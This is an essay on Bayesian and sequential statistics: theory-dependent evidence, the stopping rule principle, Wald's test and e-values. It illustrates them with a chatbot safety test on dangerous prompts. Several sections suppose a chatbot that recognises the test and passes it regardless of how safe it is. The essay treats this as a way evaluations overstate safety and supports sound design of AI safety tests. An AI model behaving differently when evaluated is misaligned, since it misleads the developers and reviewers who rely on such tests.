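The two propositions were independent before the look and stay independent after it, so discovering the tint cannot lower the probability of "red". A developer who writes down "safe: 0.93" and discards the test records has a similar problem. If someone later discredits the test, the developer cannot tell how much of the 0.93 came from the clean batch, and so cannot work out how much to subtract.

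### Christensen's objection and Gallow's rule

Christensen (1992) had already argued that models based on Jeffrey's rule, including Field's with its fixed factors, could not accommodate an important part of holism. As Weisberg explains the objection, Field's new probability for "red" depends only on the old probability for "red" and the number attached to the experience, so a belief about the lights cannot affect the update. Accepting the objection means giving up the fixed factors, and with them the result that the order of evidence makes no difference. Christensen surveyed the prospects for a better theory but did not supply a replacement rule.

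Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (2014), does supply one. He treats an experience as teaching different things under different background theories. In his example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. If the lighting is normal, she has learned that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has learned nothing about the cube's colour. His rule updates separately within each theory and then averages, using the prior probabilities of the theories as weights:

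P′(H) = Σ P(H | tᵢ and eᵢ) · P(tᵢ),

where eᵢ is what the experience teaches if theory tᵢ is true. Sabeen starts with a probability of 0.9 for normal lighting and 0.5 for a red cube. After looking, her probability for a red cube is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. If she then learns that the lighting was trick lighting, it returns to 0.5, as it should.

Gallow acknowledges that the simple rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, however well or badly they predicted what happened. In the chatbot example, with a 50% chance that the chatbot recognised the test, the rule averages 0.93 and 0.5 and gives 0.71, but the correct answer is 0.61. A chatbot that recognises the test always passes, while one that does not passes only about a third of the time, so a clean batch should raise the probability of recognition from 50% to 75%, but the rule leaves it at 50%. Gallow adds a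 correction factor for each theory, based on how well it predicted the evidence that the competing theories agree on. The corrected rule gives 0.61 here but, as Gallow also acknowledges, is far more complicated.

The other drawback is that successive updates by the simple rule can give different results depending on their order. Gallow avoids this by having people keep all their evidence, combine it, and apply the rule again to their initial probabilities whenever they get new evidence. This demands a lot of a person's memory, but it is reasonable to expect of a developer, who can store every test transcript and recalculate when someone finds a fault in one.

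Others deny that a new rule is necessary. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, observes that in Weisberg's argument the look changes only one's confidence in "red". Someone whose confidence changed only in this way has no idea that the change came from their eyes, so they have no reason to reverse it when they hear about the lights. If they do know that it came from their eyes, the look affected more than one proposition, and the input to Jeffrey's rule must include all of them.

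*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* describes such an input, in which the person assigns new probabilities to the four combinations of jellybean colour and lighting instead of to "red" and "not red". Rigidity then causes no problem, because the input already includes the new dependence between colour and lighting. Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization* both conclude that Gallow's rules are special cases of Jeffrey's. But the person has to work out the four probabilities before applying the rule, and that was the difficult part. The philosopher Brian Miller accepts that this work falls outside the rule. He holds that conditionalization was only ever one part of the Bayesian theory of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence.

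This defence seems right, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. A rule can take account of a defect in a test only if someone has listed the defect as a possibility and said how probable each result would be if the test had it. The problem Weisberg describes arises when nobody has done this.

### How often later evidence should overturn a favourable result

A reviewer at 0.93 knows that more tests may follow and might wonder which way they will move the figure. On average, they should not move it at all. If E is any result that the next test might produce, then

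P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not-E) · P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H).

The left-hand side is the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, and it equals the current probability. This is called conservation of expected evidence. For the reviewer at 0.93, who is sure that the test is sound, the next batch of 99 has a 57% chance of being clean. A clean batch would raise the reviewer's probability to about 0.99, and a batch that isn't clean would lower it, on average, to about 0.84. The weighted average is 0.93.

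Dividing the second outcome by the number of failures shows how unequal the possible changes are.

| Failures in the next batch | Chance of this result | New probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.40 |
| 4 or more | 2.7% | 0.05 on average |

A single failure modestly raises the reviewer's confidence that the chatbot is safe, because one failure in 99 is about twice as probable for a safe chatbot as for an unsafe one. The next batch therefore has about an 86% chance of raising that confidence and a 14% chance of lowering it by a larger amount. Later results will usually agree with an honest early result, but occasionally they will sharply reverse it.

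If "overturn" means bringing the probability of "safe" below one half, the next batch has about a 5.5% chance of doing so. For later evidence of any kind, the chance that the probability of "safe" is below one half on any chosen date is at most about 15%. This is because the reviewer now gives "unsafe" a probability of about 0.075, and the expected value of that probability on any later date is also 0.075. If it had more than a 15% chance of being 0.5 or higher on that date, its expected value would be more than 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.

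A developer could use this limit to check its own record. Suppose it has given 100 chatbots a probability of 0.93 of being safe and later retests all of them, not just those already in doubt. It should expect at most about 15 reversals. If there are 40, the original probabilities were almost certainly too high. But finding no reversals after thorough retesting would also be suspicious, because the developer should expect seven or eight of the 100 to be unsafe.

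The same principle applies to investigations of the test. In the earlier example, the reviewer who allowed a 20% chance of a recognisable test had a confidence of 0.82 after the clean batch. An investigation would change that to either 0.93 or 0.61, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.82. So a developer who expects an investigation to lower its confidence should lower it now.

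### How often evidence misleads

Sometimes a sound test produces strong evidence for a false hypothesis. There is a simple limit on how often this can happen. Suppose that the chatbot is in fact unsafe, and consider all the results that would favour "safe" by a likelihood ratio of k or more. For each such result x,

P(x | safe) ≥ k · P(x | unsafe), so P(x | unsafe) ≤ P(x | safe) / k.

If we add up these inequalities over all such results, the left-hand side becomes the probability that an unsafe chatbot produces one of them. The right-hand side is at most 1/k, because the probabilities given "safe" add up to at most 1. So evidence that favours a false hypothesis by 20 to 1 or more turns up at most 5% of the time.

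For the clean batch, k is 12.4 and the limit is 8.1%. The probability that an unsafe chatbot passes is 4.9%, which is below the limit because a safe chatbot also fails 39% of the time. The limit does not depend on the prior or the batch size. It applies to a ratio calculated once, and a stronger version covers ratios recalculated as the data arrive.

### When the description of the test is wrong

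Both results assume that the probabilities in the calculation are correct. The limit of 1/k uses the probability that an unsafe chatbot would pass, and a reviewer who overlooks recognition gets that probability wrong. The reviewer believes that at most 8.1% of unsafe chatbots would produce such a favourable result, when in fact 52% would.

Repeating the test makes the error larger. Suppose that any chatbot able to recognise one batch can recognise every batch of that kind, and that a chatbot passes five in a row. A reviewer who is sure that the test is sound will raise 12.4 to the fifth power and conclude that the evidence favours "safe" by about 295,000 to 1. On that reasoning, an unsafe chatbot would pass all five batches about once in 3.5 million attempts. In fact it would pass all five half the time, and the correct ratio is about 1.1.

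Conservation of expected evidence doesn't reveal the mistake either. Under this principle, the reviewer's expected future probability equals the present one, but the reviewer calculates that expectation with the same mistaken probabilities. If the reviewer has given recognition a probability of exactly zero, conditionalization can never raise it, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. To take recognition seriously, the reviewer has to start again with a different prior.

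One remedy is to give the test to chatbots already known to fail on 3% of dangerous requests. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing if the test is sound and a 52% chance if it is recognisable. If five out of ten passed, the evidence would favour "recognisable" by more than 4,000 to 1, and the developer would know not to rely on the clean batch. However, the comparison chatbots have to be as good at spotting a test as the chatbot the developer wants to release. An older, weaker chatbot might fail a recognisable test because it did not recognise it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the test was sound.

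## Theory: does the reason for stopping change what the data show?

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. The usual test asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme, and the answer depends on why the tossing stopped. If the experimenter planned to toss twelve times, the probability of nine or more heads is 299/4096, or about 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the probability of nine or more heads before then is 67/2048, or about 0.033. With the customary 5% limit, the experimenter can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the second plan but not the first.

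Likelihoods lead to a different answer. If θ is the probability of heads, the probability of nine heads and three tails is

220 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³ with twelve planned tosses, and

55 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³ when tossing stops at the third tail.

If the plan is to toss a coin 12 times, nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders. Only 55 of those orders end in a tail, as they must if the plan is to stop at the third tail. The number of possible orders doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so it cancels in a likelihood ratio. Under either plan, the result favours a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair coin by 4.8 to 1.

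The same puzzle arises with the 99-prompt test. Suppose two developers each get 99 refusals at the first attempt. The first would have treated a failed batch as final. The second would have run another 99 prompts and released the chatbot if all of those were refused. A chatbot that fails on 3% of dangerous requests passes the first developer's procedure 4.9% of the time and the second's 9.6% of the time. Anyone who judges evidence by error rates therefore has to treat the two results differently, even though neither developer ran a second batch.

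### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, everything an experiment reveals about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. Two results whose likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor therefore support the same conclusions. This implies the narrower stopping rule principle, which is that the evidential relationship between the data and a hypothesis does not depend on the stopping rule (Fletcher, 2023, *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*).

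The principle covers only noninformative stopping rules, which reveal nothing about the hypothesis beyond what the data reveal. Fletcher separates the probability of a result into two factors:

P(data, stop after n) = g(data, θ) · s(n, data).

Here g is the probability that the coin lands as it did, and s is the probability that the experimenter carries on after each earlier toss and stops after the nth. Even if s depends heavily on the tosses, it cancels from every likelihood ratio as long as it does not involve θ. For example, stopping as soon as heads are ahead is a noninformative rule, because the decision depends only on the observed tosses.

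Someone who updates by conditionalization will normally already accept the likelihood principle. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that other people should accept it too, because it follows from two principles that many statisticians found acceptable. Under the sufficiency principle, two results are equally good evidence if they agree on a summary that keeps everything relevant to θ. Under the conditionality principle, if a random draw decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence depends only on the experiment that was run.

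Suppose the experimenter draws a card, then tosses a coin twelve times if the card is red, or until the third tail if it is black. In this combined experiment, "red, nine heads and three tails" and "black, nine heads and three tails" have proportional likelihoods, so a sufficient summary can merge them, which makes them equivalent evidence. By conditionality, the card is irrelevant, so each result means the same as it would have without the draw. Nine heads and three tails are therefore the same evidence under either plan.

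The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle because two of its steps conflict for anyone who judges evidence by error rates. Merging the two results means calculating error rates over both plans, but conditionality allows only the plan the experimenter used. Birnbaum himself had given up both conditionality and the likelihood principle by 1969. Anyone who wants stopping rules to matter still has to say which step of his proof fails.

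### What repeated looks do to error rates

The case against the stopping rule principle begins with a calculation that Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe published in 1969. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a researcher tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each batch and stops at the first significant result. The false positive rate is about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten. These rates are lower than the 23% and 40% that separate tests on fresh data would give, because each look includes the data from earlier looks. Without a limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain eventually, although it may take an enormous amount of data. Group sequential designs keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look.

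Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, quotes Mayo's complaint that trying again and again lets experimenters reach any significance level they like when the null hypothesis is true. She argues from the principle that data are poor evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing the claim as false. Someone who keeps sampling until the result is significant has little chance of finding out that there is no effect. Mayo therefore thinks a measure of evidence leaves out something important if it gives this person's result the same weight as an identical result from a fixed sample.

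In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo describes a dinner at which someone kept phoning in with news of an experiment. The experimenter continued sampling after each disappointing result until trial 169, when the result was 1.96 standard deviations from the null, just enough for significance. Everyone else at the table laughed at the idea that the experimenter's intentions could change the statistics. Mayo calls this reasoning the "argument from intentions", and she thinks it misdescribes the problem. The number of chances to stop affects how often the procedure goes wrong, regardless of what the experimenter intended.

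In *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, Backe (1999) accepts that the stopping rule does not enter a Bayesian analysis of the data, but argues that it affects an experiment's reliability, meaning how well the planned procedure can be expected to tell the hypotheses apart. He concludes that once reliability counts, some kinds of optional stopping are unacceptable to Bayesians as well as to their opponents.

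### The Bayesian replies

In 1952 George Barnard told Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, that stopping rules were irrelevant. Savage later recalled thinking it a scandal that a statistician could say so. By 1962 he could hardly believe that anyone resisted the idea. In 1963 he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman told psychologists that they could stop collecting data when they were tired, when the phone rang or when they ran out of money, without having planned to.

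Their main objection was that the design of a sequential experiment is determined by what the experimenter intended, which nobody else can observe. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach later imagined two collaborators with different private plans. In the coin example, one might intend to toss twelve times and the other to stop at the third tail. If the third tail comes on the twelfth toss, both are content to stop, and they never discover that they disagreed. It seems odd that they would have to agree on which plan they were following before they could say what the tosses showed.

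Sprenger is more concerned about dishonesty. In his example, an experimenter gets 29 successes in 46 trials, which gives a p-value of 0.052 if the sample size was fixed in advance. If she claims she had always meant to stop at the 17th failure, the p-value becomes 0.036 and she can publish. Inventing data would be risky because others might fail to replicate the result, but Sprenger thinks nobody could catch her lying about her plan.

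This objection is somewhat weaker now that researchers can register a plan before they collect data. Courts also routinely establish people's intentions. If the collaborators really had no agreed plan, a reader can calculate the p-value under each collaborator's plan and report both. The objection remains strong for AI evaluations with no plan on record, because a developer who never wrote down when testing would stop may not know either.

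A better reply is that the Bayesian calculation already guards against the experimenter at Mayo's dinner, though it ignores the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, give a formula for a common case. The measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative to "no effect" is a bell curve of possible effects with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For n measurements with mean x̄, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

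exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

After 10 measurements, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero has a Bayes factor of 1.7, which is weak evidence of an effect. After 169, the same number of standard errors gives 0.52, which favours no effect by almost 2 to 1. With 169 measurements, 1.96 standard errors corresponds to a very small estimated effect, and most of the effects the alternative hypothesis allows would have produced a larger estimate.

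### When a Bayesian can be led to a foregone conclusion

In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to make a chosen hypothesis more probable. Conservation of expected evidence makes this impossible with an ordinary prior. According to Sprenger, they found that someone who stops only when the posterior passes a threshold runs a substantial risk of never stopping.

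This risk is easy to calculate for the earlier choice between a safe chatbot (0.5% failure rate) and an unsafe one (3%). Suppose a developer counts every answer and keeps testing until the evidence favours "safe" by 12.4 to 1, the ratio for 99 clean prompts. A safe chatbot always reaches that ratio, after about 155 prompts on average. An unsafe one reaches it only about 8% of the time, even with unlimited testing, because its failures lower the ratio towards zero. The chance of false reassurance therefore rises from 4.9% for a single batch of 99 prompts to about 8%. In return, the 39% of safe chatbots that would fail at least once in the first batch eventually pass.

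The protection depends on the prior and on counting every answer, not just those in the latest batch. Some Bayesians use improper priors, which spread belief over an infinite range and do not add up to 1. If the prior for an average is flat over all real numbers, for example, the 95% interval is the same as the classical one, so someone who samples until the interval excludes zero will succeed even if the average is exactly zero. Armitage raised an objection of this kind in 1959. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld traced such cases to a failure of countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true.

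The choice of hypotheses can also cause problems. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, defend the principle by pointing out that detectives, spam filters and children learning to speak all use evidence as it comes without adjusting for a stopping rule. But they also show that the principle gives little protection when an effect is exactly zero and the only hypotheses are "positive" and "negative". The Bayes factor then drifts at random, so a patient researcher can wait until it favours either one.

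A chatbot with a failure rate of 1.4%, for which both hypotheses are false, creates the same difficulty. At about that rate, the gains from refusals and the losses from failures balance, so the ratio of "safe" to "unsafe" has no tendency to rise or fall. A developer waiting for 12.4 to 1 in favour of "safe" and a critic waiting for 12.4 to 1 in favour of "unsafe" will both get the result they are waiting for, even though both calculate correctly.

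### Stopping rules as a matter of design

Sprenger tries to settle the dispute by separating the planning of an experiment from the interpretation of its results. The stopping rule affects an experiment's cost and how informative it is likely to be, so Bayesians have good reason to choose it carefully beforehand. Afterwards, he argues, the rule adds nothing to what the data show. Steele draws a similar distinction in *Persistent Experimenters, Stopping Rules, and Statistical Inference*, arguing that the full range of possible results is relevant to both classical and Bayesian statisticians when they plan an experiment, but that once the result is in, the other possible results matter only for classical inference.

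Confusing these stages does not fully explain why people distrust persistent experimenters. Backe suggested an explanation of this kind, but Fletcher notes Steele's rejection of it and agrees with her. People who distrust the result at trial 169 usually know that the experiment is over, but they still think the result itself is worth less.

Sprenger also argues that frequentists cannot justify their preference for using the actual stopping rule on their own terms. Always testing at the 5% level using that rule has a lower expected loss than treating all data as if the sample size had been fixed, but only for some values of the unknown quantity; for others the loss is higher. To prefer the first policy, a frequentist would need expectations about which values are likely, and frequentists hope to do without such expectations.

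However, the argument applies equally to a policy that ignores the stopping rule and chooses between hypotheses by tossing a coin. The problem seems to come from the fixed 5% level. A frequentist can avoid it by demanding stronger evidence as samples grow, while still taking account of the stopping rule.

### The exchange over simulations

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested the Bayesian claim by simulation. He generated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations, and calculated the posterior odds for every one. He picked out the experiments whose odds were close to 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. Of these, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. When he let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations, the posterior odds still matched the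 actual proportions.

Rouder was answering critics, including Adam Sanborn and Thomas Hills, who had shown that optional stopping can greatly increase the chance of getting evidence in a desired direction. He did not dispute their numbers. In his own simulations, stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, with a maximum of 25 observations, gave false positives 11.5% of the time. But he objected that they had judged Bayesian odds by a frequentist standard. Posterior odds are supposed to indicate how probable the hypotheses are given the data, and they still did so under optional stopping.

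De Heide and Grünwald agree with the mathematics but question how much it proves. They compare Rouder's criterion to the calibration of a weather forecaster, which requires rain on 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Rouder's more general simulations drew each effect size from the same prior that the analysis used, so the odds were right on average over that prior. De Heide and Grünwald call this prior calibration. They also ask for strong calibration, where the odds are right for each value of the unknown quantity.

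In the chatbot test, suppose a reviewer thinks an unsafe chatbot is equally likely to fail on 3% or 10% of dangerous requests. The reviewer then needs only 72 prompts without a failure to reach odds of 12.4 to 1 in favour of "safe". If every unsafe chatbot actually fails on 3%, the same result favours "safe" by only about 6 to 1. The reviewer's odds, though correct for the assumed mixture of chatbots, therefore overstate the evidence for safety when applied to the real ones.

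This matters because few researchers fully believe their priors. Many use default priors, chosen for convenience or for their mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald examined a popular test whose prior for the effect size is a Cauchy distribution, a curve with very heavy tails. They point out that if maize grows to two metres on average, this prior gives a new fertiliser more than a 1 in 20 chance of adding at least six metres. They then simulated experiments with one fixed, plausible effect instead of drawing effects from the prior. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence.

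Some quantities, however, such as the unknown variance in that test, have a default prior that keeps the odds correct for every true value, even under optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald call these type 0 priors. Other default priors, which they call type I, do not depend on the experimental design but lack this property.

Type II priors depend on the design or on the stopping rule. In one regression example, a researcher plans an experiment with 40 pots of wheat and looks at the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and it isn't clear which to use. The researcher has to choose one before running Rouder's check.

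Harold Jeffreys proposed a well-known type II prior that applies to the coin in the opening example. If twelve tosses were planned, nine heads and three tails give a posterior mean of 0.731 for θ. If tossing was to stop at the third tail, Jeffreys's method produces a different prior, and the same data give a posterior mean of 0.760. A Bayesian who uses this method therefore violates the stopping rule principle, even with the data used to illustrate it.

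One could reply that real Bayesians should use priors they believe. De Heide and Grünwald tested whether several colleagues believed the Jeffreys prior they use for a fixed number of tosses. This prior makes a value of θ within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one between 0.49 and 0.51, so it favours a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. Most of the colleagues refused that bet.

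Some Bayesian tests limit the false positive rate even under optional stopping. If the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, a researcher who starts from even odds and rejects the null only when the posterior odds in its favour fall below 0.05 will reject a true null at most 5% of the time, however often they check the data. This limit does not hold for every default Bayesian test with a more complicated null hypothesis. De Heide and Grünwald recommend tests based on e-values for researchers who want to stop optionally and still control false positives.

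Rouder's result holds for researchers whose prior matches what they believe. For the default tests that most researchers use, de Heide and Grünwald have the better argument, because the odds the software reports can be more misleading when the researcher uses them to decide when to stop.

### Steel's and Fletcher's arguments

The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in 2003 that Bayesians need not accept the stopping rule principle. The principle follows if the strength of evidence depends only on the prior and posterior probabilities of the hypothesis, but Bayesians have proposed other measures. One subtracts the probability of the data under the rival hypothesis from their probability under the favoured one. Suppose the favoured hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the rival is that it is fair. Nine heads and three tails then score 0.20 if the plan was to toss twelve times,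 and 0.05 if it was to stop at the third tail. Steel adds in *Bayes and LP* that common statements of the likelihood principle have more than one reading, so one must specify the sense in which a Bayesian is committed to it.

Steel is right that the principle does not follow from conditionalization alone. But the subtraction measure is sensitive to the stopping rule only when the experimenter reports the totals instead of the exact order of the tosses. If the experimenter reports the order, the data have the same probability under both plans, and the difference in scores disappears. A worry about persistent experimenters should not depend on whether they recorded the order of their tosses.

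Fletcher tries to state Mayo's worry in terms that Bayesians cannot dismiss as frequentist. He defines the unreliability of an experiment as the probability that it supports a hypothesis beyond some chosen strength when a rival is true. The definition works with any measure of support, including likelihood ratios. He argues that under the stopping rule principle, very unreliable experiments can provide strong support, and results can count as equivalent even when the experiments behind them differ greatly in reliability. He does not expect to convert committed defenders of the principle, but thinks they must admit that, on their view, reliability has no bearing on evidence.

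The strength of the first argument depends on the hypotheses. When the choice is between a 0.5% chatbot and a 3% one, an unsafe chatbot can produce support of 12.4 to 1 for "safe" no more than about 8% of the time under any stopping rule, provided the developer counts all the data. The argument is much stronger against improper priors, where false support can be certain. The second argument applies even to the simple case, because a Bayesian gives a clean first batch the same weight whether the procedure behind it leads to false reassurance 4.9% or 8% of the time. The Bayesian can answer that those percentages describe the procedure, while the question was about this chatbot. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

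### What both sides accept

Much of the suspicion of persistent testers is about missing data, which Bayesians and frequentists both treat as a defect. Suppose a developer runs up to five batches of 99 prompts and reports only the first clean one. A safe chatbot produces at least one clean batch about 99% of the time, and an unsafe one about 22% of the time. For a reader who knows this policy but not how many batches failed, the report favours "safe" by about 4.5 to 1, rather than the 12.4 to 1 that a clean batch would give if only one had been run. A Bayesian corrects the figure because the evidence is the selective report, and a frequentist corrects it because retesting raises the error rate.

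Both sides also agree that the choice of stopping rule matters when planning a test, and that it matters afterwards if it reveals something the experimenter knew. If a medical trial ends early because its published interim results look good, everyone can take into account the data behind that decision. But if a developer ends a test at 99 prompts because an engineer has privately warned that the next ones will go badly, the decision uses information that is missing from the record. In the second case, the factor s in Fletcher's formula depends on the failure rate and no longer cancels.

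Suppose such warnings lead to early stopping in 10% of tests of safe chatbots and 40% of tests of unsafe ones. Learning that the developer stopped for this reason divides the odds on "safe" by 4. The ratio for the 99 clean prompts falls from 12.4 to 3.1, so a reviewer who started at even odds should give "safe" a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.93. The reviewer can make this correction only if the developer says why the test ended.

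## Methods: testing repeatedly while keeping errors in check

A developer who chooses a stopping rule in advance can limit the chance of false reassurance, whether or not the rule affects what the data mean. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic method during the Second World War for inspecting manufactured goods. It lets an inspector stop testing once the results are clear enough, which is often long before a fixed sample would be complete.

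### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test recalculates a likelihood ratio after every observation and compares it with two thresholds. Take the ratio in favour of a safe chatbot (0.5% failure rate) over an unsafe one (3%). Let α be the acceptable chance of passing an unsafe chatbot and β the acceptable chance of failing a safe one. The developer

- passes the chatbot if the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α,
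- fails it if the ratio drops to β/(1 − α), and
- otherwise submits another prompt.

The thresholds follow from the limit on how often evidence is misleading. If a pass requires a ratio of at least A, an unsafe chatbot passes at most 1/A times as often as a safe one. Safe chatbots should pass with probability 1 − β, so setting (1 − β)/A equal to α gives the upper threshold. The same argument, applied to safe chatbots that fail, gives the lower threshold.

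With α at 5% and β at 10%, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. The chatbot passes after 114 prompts without a failure. It fails the test if a second failure comes within the first 54 prompts, or a third within the first 125. The thresholds are slightly inexact because the ratio usually jumps past them. The true chance of passing an unsafe chatbot is about 5.2%, and of failing a safe one about 5.5%. The test takes about 158 prompts on average for a safe chatbot and 91 for an unsafe one. A fixed-length test with similar error rates needs 257 prompts and passes the chatbot if it fails on three or fewer.

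The thresholds in Wald's test are easy to reverse. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) to detect whether an update has made them worse. The test's ratio rises as evidence of a decline accumulates, but in the paper's proof, a high ratio appears to lead to the conclusion that nothing has changed. A developer who copied that step into a release procedure would approve the agents that had declined most.

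### Looking at planned intervals

Analysing the results of a clinical trial after every patient is rarely practical, so group sequential designs allow a fixed number of looks at the accumulating data, with a threshold for each. The table gives the thresholds for two standard designs, one published by Stuart Pocock in 1977 and the other by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979. The thresholds are in standard errors from the null hypothesis, for five equally spaced looks and an overall false positive rate of 5%, counting errors in both directions.

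| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The uncorrected thresholds give the 14% false positive rate that Armitage and his co-authors calculated. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, so it stops early more often than O'Brien and Fleming's, but a test statistic of 2.2 at the last look is not significant. O'Brien and Fleming's design requires very strong evidence at the start and ends close to the ordinary threshold. It suits anyone who distrusts early favourable results, because only a p-value of about 0.000005 or lower can end the study at the first look.

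Both designs require the researchers to fix the number of looks in advance. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement with a method called alpha spending. The researchers choose a function that sets how much of the 5% chance of a false positive they can use by the time they have collected any given fraction of the data. At each look, they set the threshold so that the total chance of a false positive so far equals the function's value. Halfway through the data, that value is 3.1% for a function that imitates Pocock's design and about 0.6% for one that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's. The researchers can then look at any time, as long as the results so far do not influence when they look.

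The thresholds in the table assume that the test statistic follows a bell curve. That is a poor approximation when even an unsafe chatbot fails only about three times in 99 prompts, but the developer can spend alpha using exact probabilities instead. Suppose the developer submits 122 prompts and passes the chatbot if it fails none of them. An unsafe chatbot has a 2.4% chance of passing at this stage. If the chatbot fails exactly once, the developer submits 42 more prompts and passes it if it fails none of those, which adds 2.6 percentage points to an unsafe chatbot's chance of passing. The total is just under 5%, and a safe chatbot passes 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the 99-prompt test.

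### E-values and the 118-prompt test

Methods based on e-values do not require a testing schedule. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that give no advantage if the hypothesis is true. Turning $1 into $20 is then evidence that the hypothesis is false, although it could also happen by luck.

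Take "the failure rate is at least 3%" as the null hypothesis and 0.5% as the alternative. The e-value then changes by the same factors as the odds on "safe" did earlier, 0.995/0.97 for each pass and 0.005/0.03, or 1/6, for each failure. If the true rate is exactly 3%, the expected multiplier for one prompt is

0.97 × (0.995/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.005/0.03) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

If the true rate is higher, the expected multiplier is lower, for example about 0.98 at 5%. The gambler therefore has no advantage against any chatbot covered by the null hypothesis.

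This is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test under another name. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that the e-value test for two simple hypotheses is Wald's test without the lower threshold. The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If Eₜ is the running e-value after t observations and the null hypothesis is true, then

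P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20. The game gives no advantage, so the gambler's expected final holding is at most $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, that expected holding would be more than $1. So an unsafe chatbot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the developer checks after every prompt and never sets a limit. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) write in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that the test controls false positives whatever data-dependent stopping rule the researcher uses.

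The e-value reaches 20 after 118 prompts without a failure, whereas the fixed test needs 99. Each failure requires about 70 further passes, so a chatbot that has failed once needs 190 prompts in total, and one that has failed twice needs 261. The e-value takes 19 more prompts in a run without failures, but it lets testers check the results at any time and continue after a failure.

Setting the alternative to 0% instead of 0.5% shows what the second freedom does. Each pass then multiplies the e-value by 1/0.97, so it reaches 20 after 99 clean prompts. But a single failure multiplies it by zero, and later passes cannot restore it. The fixed test is therefore already an e-value test, with an alternative that allows no failures.

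The e-value also measures how much the probability that an unsafe chatbot will finish all 99 prompts without a failure has grown since the start. That probability is 4.9% at the start and 22% after 50 clean prompts, which is 4.6 times as high, so the e-value at that point is 4.6. Brannath and Fischer prove that, in general, the chance that a planned test will still reject a true null hypothesis, divided by the chance at the outset, is an e-value. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, build a stopping rule on the same probability. At each step they treat the future observations as missing, predict whether the classical test would reject, and stop once rejection is likely enough. They report near-optimal power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and substantially smaller samples.

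How long an e-value test takes depends on the true failure rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average number of observations needed is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average gain in the log of the e-value per observation. This gives about 183 prompts for a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time and about 410 for one that fails 1% of the time. If the failure rate is above 1.4% but still meets the 3% requirement, the e-value tends to fall, and most such chatbots never reach the threshold of 20. A poor choice of alternative wastes prompts and delays good models, but it does not increase the chance of passing a bad one.

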